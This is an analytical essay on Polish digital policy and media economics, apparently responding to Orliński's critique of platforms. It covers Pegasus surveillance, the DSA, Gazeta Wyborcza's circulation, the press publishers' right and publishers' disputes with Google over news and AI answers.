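The worst Polish abuses came from the state. Between 2017 and 2022, three Polish services used Pegasus, Israeli spyware that takes over a phone, against 578 people, according to the prosecutor general's April 2024 figures. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that attackers had broken into Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, when he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. Pegasus reads messages on the phone itself, so its operators don't need a profile from Google.

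In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for five Poles, including two Panoptykon activists, who had complained about Poland's surveillance law. The court found that the country's rules on secret surveillance, the storage of everyone's communications data and counter-terrorism violated the right to private life. People had no effective way to find out whether the authorities had watched them, or to challenge it. Orliński's phrase about a censorship nobody notices describes this kind of surveillance well, but the culprit is the state, which Szpunar accused him of overlooking.

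Dziekan-Łanucha doubts that protests and lawsuits will change the companies' overall strategy. She cites the scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, who advise people to surround themselves with false information so that their profiles become unreliable. Invented searches might mislead an advertiser, but they do not protect against spyware.

### The DSA in Poland

In 2018 Facebook removed the pages of SIN, a Polish organisation that advises drug users on reducing harm. It cited its community standards without explaining what SIN had done wrong. SIN sued with Panoptykon's help, and a Warsaw court ruled in March 2024 that Facebook had acted unlawfully.

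The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how platforms moderate content, explain their decisions and handle risks to society. A platform that removes a post or shows it to fewer people must tell the author why. Platforms must also explain the main criteria they use to recommend content, and the largest ones must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep such a feed once they had chosen it, because its apps kept switching them back to the profiled one.

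These rules address Orliński's complaint about hidden censorship better than anything that existed in 2013, but they help authors more than readers. Someone whose post Facebook has pushed down should receive an explanation, while the people who would otherwise have seen it still don't know they missed anything.

The DSA applies directly in Poland, and the Commission supervises the largest platforms. Each country also needs its own authority to handle complaints, and in May 2025 the Commission took Poland to court for not giving an authority the necessary powers. The Polish parliament then passed a law that would have granted those powers and let officials order platforms to block illegal content. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026 and compared the law to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The government replied that the law was aimed at crimes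 such as fraud and child abuse. After the veto, Poles whose posts had disappeared could only complain to the platform, try a dispute body in another EU country or go to court, where SIN had waited nearly five years for its ruling.

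## Pay for journalists and other creators

Orliński complains that every page in Google's results and every post in a Facebook feed is somebody's work, and that the platform seldom pays for it. According to Szpunar, he also thinks the companies' battles online are making the real world poorer. She does not summarize his chapters on work and culture, so the details of his argument there are unknown. His main claim can still be tested, and his own newspaper provides much of the evidence.

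### What happens to one article's income

The sums in this example are invented. A reporter at a Kraków daily spends two days on an article about a hospital. The article costs the paper 1,000 zł (about €240), and a car dealer pays 3,000 zł for the advertisement printed beside it. The remaining 2,000 zł helps pay for printing, editors and articles that no advertiser wants to appear next to.

Online, 10,000 people open the article and advertisers pay 20 zł per thousand views, so the paper earns 200 zł. The reporter's two days of work still cost it 1,000 zł. The dealer now gives his 3,000 zł to Google, which shows his advertisement to people searching for a used car.

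Suppose that 6,000 of those readers came from Google, and that Google then starts putting an AI-written answer above its links. If 19% fewer of them click, the paper loses 1,140 readers and another 23 zł. The 19% comes from a study by the analytics firm Senuto, cited in the Reuters Institute's *Poland* (2026). The study covered more than 1,400 Polish websites up to June 2025 and associated these answers, called AI Overviews, with a fall of about 19% in click-through rates over a year. Other changes during that year may have contributed.

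The newspaper in the example loses far more when the car dealer leaves than when Google answers readers' questions itself. But Google earns the dealer's money without using the hospital article. The dealer moved his advertising because people searching for a car are better prospects than people reading about a hospital. A newspaper can reasonably ask to be paid when Google displays its work, but it has no obvious claim to the money of an advertiser who found a better place to advertise. Orliński's complaint applies better to Facebook and YouTube, where users make nearly everything people go to see.

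### Would everyone become a creator?

Orliński used the 90-9-1 rule to argue against the early hope that amateurs would take over much of this work. If only 1% of users create anything, the other 99% still depend on a small group, and it matters whether its members can make a living. Szpunar agrees and adds that the internet user and the television viewer on the couch are often the same person, whose habits do not change with the device.

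The rule is approximate. Jakob Nielsen, a Danish expert on website design, popularised it in 2006 as a pattern found in many online communities. It holds well in some. Trevor van Mierlo found in 2014 that the most active 1% of users on four health forums had written about three quarters of the posts. But a BBC survey in 2012 found that 77% of Britons online took part in some way.

Both results can be true because the rule describes one site at a time. Someone who only reads Wikipedia may write half the posts on a fishing forum, so the rule doesn't show that 90% of people never create anything.

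It also counts contributions without regard to their value. Even if 77% of people post holiday photographs, that does not replace the work of the reporter at the hospital. But a tiny unpaid minority wrote Wikipedia, so a small number of creators does not prove that amateurs have failed. Wikipedia's rules do, however, require its editors to rely on published sources, many of which are newspapers that pay their reporters.

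### Gazeta Wyborcza since 2003

Orliński's newspaper sold more than half a million copies a day in 2003, but it had lost most of those sales by the time his book came out in 2013.

| Year | Average print circulation | Digital subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 542,000 | None |
| 2010 | 319,000 | None |
| 2013 | 190,000 | Introduced for the whole site in February 2014 |
| 2019 | 86,000 | 200,000 |
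| 2021 | 62,000 (January) | 260,000 |

*Gazeta Wyborcza* had about as many paying readers in 2021 as in 2010, if few people paid for both the print and digital versions. Its digital subscriptions passed 300,000 in December 2022, according to Agora's *Wyborcza with over 300,000 digital subscriptions*. Its print circulation fell below 27,000 in the summer of 2025.

The paper had less money. *Subscriptions*, a Polish analysis of its finances, concludes that digital subscriptions can win back readers and may become the main source of funding for the press, but do not stop revenue from falling. They bring in less than print sales did, and online advertising also earns less. In the spring of 2026, the Polish payment system BLIK advertised the paper's digital Premium package to new subscribers at 89 zł for the first year, or about 24 groszy (6 euro cents) a day (BLIK, 2026).

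In January 2026 Agora announced that it would cut up to 166 jobs across its newspaper, websites and radio stations, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland’s leading media group announces large-scale redundancies* (2026). SightsIn Plus' *Polish media giant Agora SA to cut 6.5% of workforce* puts the planned cuts at 13.5% of staff, or about 60 people, at the company that publishes Gazeta Wyborcza, and at 25.8% at the news portal Gazeta.pl. The portal has no print edition, so the decline of print cannot explain the deepest of these cuts.

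Some of the 60 worked in sales and support, and it is unclear how many were journalists. No figures have turned up for what Polish journalists earned before and after the platforms grew. The job cuts support Orliński's warning about lost work, but they don't show whether those who kept their jobs became poorer.

### How much of this did the platforms cause?

Gazeta Wyborcza lost 41% of its print circulation between 2003 and 2010, though Facebook did not have a Polish version until 2008. The tabloid *Fakt*, launched in 2003, took over as the best-selling daily. Polish portals such as Onet and Wirtualna Polska gave news away, as did Agora's own Gazeta.pl, so publishers helped teach readers that online news was free. Classified advertisements, once a dependable source of income for newspapers, moved to sites such as OLX and Allegro, neither of which is among Orliński's five companies.

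The platforms probably did more damage to publishers' advertising income than to their readership. Alphabet and Meta report their revenue by region and not for Poland alone, so their share of the Polish advertising market can only be estimated. *Polski internet Q4 2025* (2026), a report by the Polish internet research company PBI, gives Google an audience of 29.2 million and Meta 26.5 million. The publishers Polsat-Interia, Ringier Axel Springer Polska and Wirtualna Polska each had between 18 and 21 million users, and Agora had 13.9 million.

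Polish publishers thus still reach a large part of the country, and they would be in less trouble if advertising money simply followed the audience. But Google also knows what people are about to buy, because they type it into the search box, and no newspaper can offer advertisers that. Part of Google's advantage was unlawful, however, since an American court found in 2025 that it had illegal monopolies in tools that publishers use to sell advertising space.

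Orliński was right that paid journalism was in danger, but the companies he blames account for only part of that danger. Without Google and Facebook, newspapers would still have had to compete with free news and free classified advertisements, though they might have kept more of their larger advertisers.

### People who do get paid

The Reuters Institute found that 11% of Poles surveyed in 2026 had paid for online news. That was two percentage points lower than a year earlier, but the change was not statistically significant.

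Platforms have also created work. YouTube gives creators in its partner programme 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos. Kanał Zero, a Polish news and commentary channel, built its audience there from 2024, opened a news website in March 2026 and launched a satellite television channel two months later. Its success is hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms only take from creators. But Kanał Zero is exceptional, and YouTube alone sets the percentage. Creators who dislike the terms can leave the programme but cannot easily take their audience with them.

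Recorded music is the best counterexample to a general decline of culture. Its worldwide revenue had been falling for years when Orliński wrote, but it rose from about $13 billion in 2014 to $29.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry federation IFPI. Paid streaming accounts for most of the recovery. These figures are totals for record companies and other recipients, so they are a poor measure of an ordinary musician's income.

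### The press publishers' right

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers a right to payment when online services reuse their articles. The right lasts two years after publication. It does not cover links or "very short extracts", and publishers must pass on an appropriate share of the money to the authors. Member states had until June 2021 to write the directive into their laws.

The Polish parliament acted three years late. In June 2024 its lower house, the Sejm, passed a bill that created the right but gave publishers little help if a platform refused to agree on a price. On 4 July hundreds of Polish news outlets published a joint appeal with the slogan "Politicians, don't kill the Polish media!" The Senate then added a role for the telecommunications regulator, UKE, and the Sejm accepted the change. The law, which took effect on 20 September 2024, also gave film-makers and actors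 a right to royalties when streaming services show their work.

Under the new procedure, publishers first negotiate with the platform. If the talks fail, UKE tries to mediate, and if that fails too, its president can set the payment. Two groups have gone through every stage with Google. One is Repropol, an association of journalists and publishers. The other is the digital publishers' association ZPWC, whose members include Agora, Wirtualna Polska and Ringier Axel Springer Polska.

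ZPWC negotiated with Google for almost a year and then spent 60 days in mediation, according to Wirtualne Media's *Fiasko mediacji wydawców z Google. W grze nawet 500 mln zł* (2026). They disagree about what journalism is worth to Google. FehrAdvice, a Swiss consultancy hired by ZPWC, estimated that Google owes Polish publishers up to 514 million zł (about €120 million) a year. ZPWC puts Google's annual revenue from Polish journalism at €196.7 million, according to Press.pl's *UKE do końca roku nie ustali wynagrodzeń za treści wykorzystywane przez Google* (September 2026), so the publishers are asking for roughly 60% of that revenue.

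Google disputes the calculation. It had earlier run its own test to measure the value of news. In November 2024 it announced that it would hide news publishers' content from 1% of its users in several EU countries, including Poland. The publishers' association, Związek Pracodawców Wydawców Cyfrowych (2024), called this an abuse of Google's dominant position. In March 2025 Google reported that the affected users had used its services 0.8% less and that its advertising revenue had not measurably changed.

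This result makes sense if Google earns most of its money from searches for hotels, insurance and used cars, and it weakens the claim that Google depends on journalism for its income. But Google designed and ran the test, which lasted only a few months. People who have trusted a search engine for years may not leave it in that time, but might if it stopped showing news permanently. The test also measured what Google would lose without the articles, while the law concerns fair payment for the articles it does use.

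Google told Rzeczpospolita that it had contracts with more than 20 Polish publishers, covering over 70 news services (*Google nieuczciwie traktuje polskie media?*, 2026). One is with the national news agency PAP, which, according to Google, accounts for about 60% of the country's news content. Google bases payments on how often it displays the content and on the advertising revenue it earns when people view it. Google gave no amounts in its statement.

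Most Polish publishers have no contract. On 5 October 2026 the competition office, UOKiK, charged four companies in the Google group with suspected abuse of their dominant position. It accuses the companies of making offers without giving publishers the data they need to judge them, such as how Google uses the articles and what it earns from them. The office can fine the companies up to 10% of revenue, but the publishers would not receive that money.

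UKE had not set any payment by early December 2026. It had extended its deadline to 26 December for Repropol and to 28 February 2027 for ZPWC (Wirtualne Media, *Wydawcy dłużej poczekają na decyzję UKE ws. pieniędzy od Google. Nowy termin*, 2026). Ewelina Żak, who heads the UKE department in charge, explained the delay in an interview (Wirtualne Media, *UKE wyliczy, ile Google ma płacić wydawcom*, 2026). Letters to Google's American company take weeks to arrive, and the office will probably need an outside expert to work out payments for several years. Appeals could then last up to three more years.

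Agora (2025) announced on 31 December that four of its companies were also seeking 207.6 million zł from the Polish state for income they had lost because the law came late. That is about 63 million zł for each year of delay. The companies had asked a court to arrange settlement talks, which is a step short of suing.

Much of the reporting on this dispute comes from people with a stake in it. Wirtualna Polska, one of the publishers claiming money, owns Wirtualne Media. Vadim Makarenko, who wrote the Reuters Institute's page on Poland, works for Ringier Axel Springer Polska. The dates and procedures are easy to check, but the estimates of what Google owes deserve the same caution as the results of Google's own test.

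### AI answers and training

No later columns or blog posts by Orliński on influencers, creative work or AI have turned up. But his complaint fits AI answers in search better than it fit the old lists of links. A link sends the reader to the newspaper's site, where the newspaper can show advertisements or sell a subscription, while an AI Overview may use the newspaper's reporting to give the reader what they need on Google's page.

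In February 2026 the European Publishers Council, whose members include Axel Springer and *The Guardian*, complained to the European Commission. According to *European Publishers File Antitrust Complaint Against Google's AI Offerings* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026), the council accused Google of abusing its dominance in search through its AI tools. Publishers could not easily refuse to have their articles used in AI answers. At that time, refusing also limited how the articles appeared in ordinary results, and few publishers could do without readers from Google.

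The Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA in the summer of 2026, including €460 million for ranking its own services, such as shopping and hotel results, above those of others. In *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026), the European Publishers Council also welcomed applying the ban on discrimination to AI Overviews. That could bring publishers more visitors, but the fine itself goes to the EU budget.

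Training is a separate dispute, because a company can train a model on an article without showing the article to readers. The 2019 directive allows companies to copy material they can lawfully access for this purpose unless the owner has objected in a form that software can read. Publishers can therefore refuse or ask for money, but only if they can tell whether a company has obeyed their objection.

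In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors in the United States $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading books from pirate libraries. The payment was not for training AI on the books, which the judge had already ruled was fair use and so needed no permission under American law. Under that ruling, a company that had bought one copy of each book would have owed the authors nothing more.
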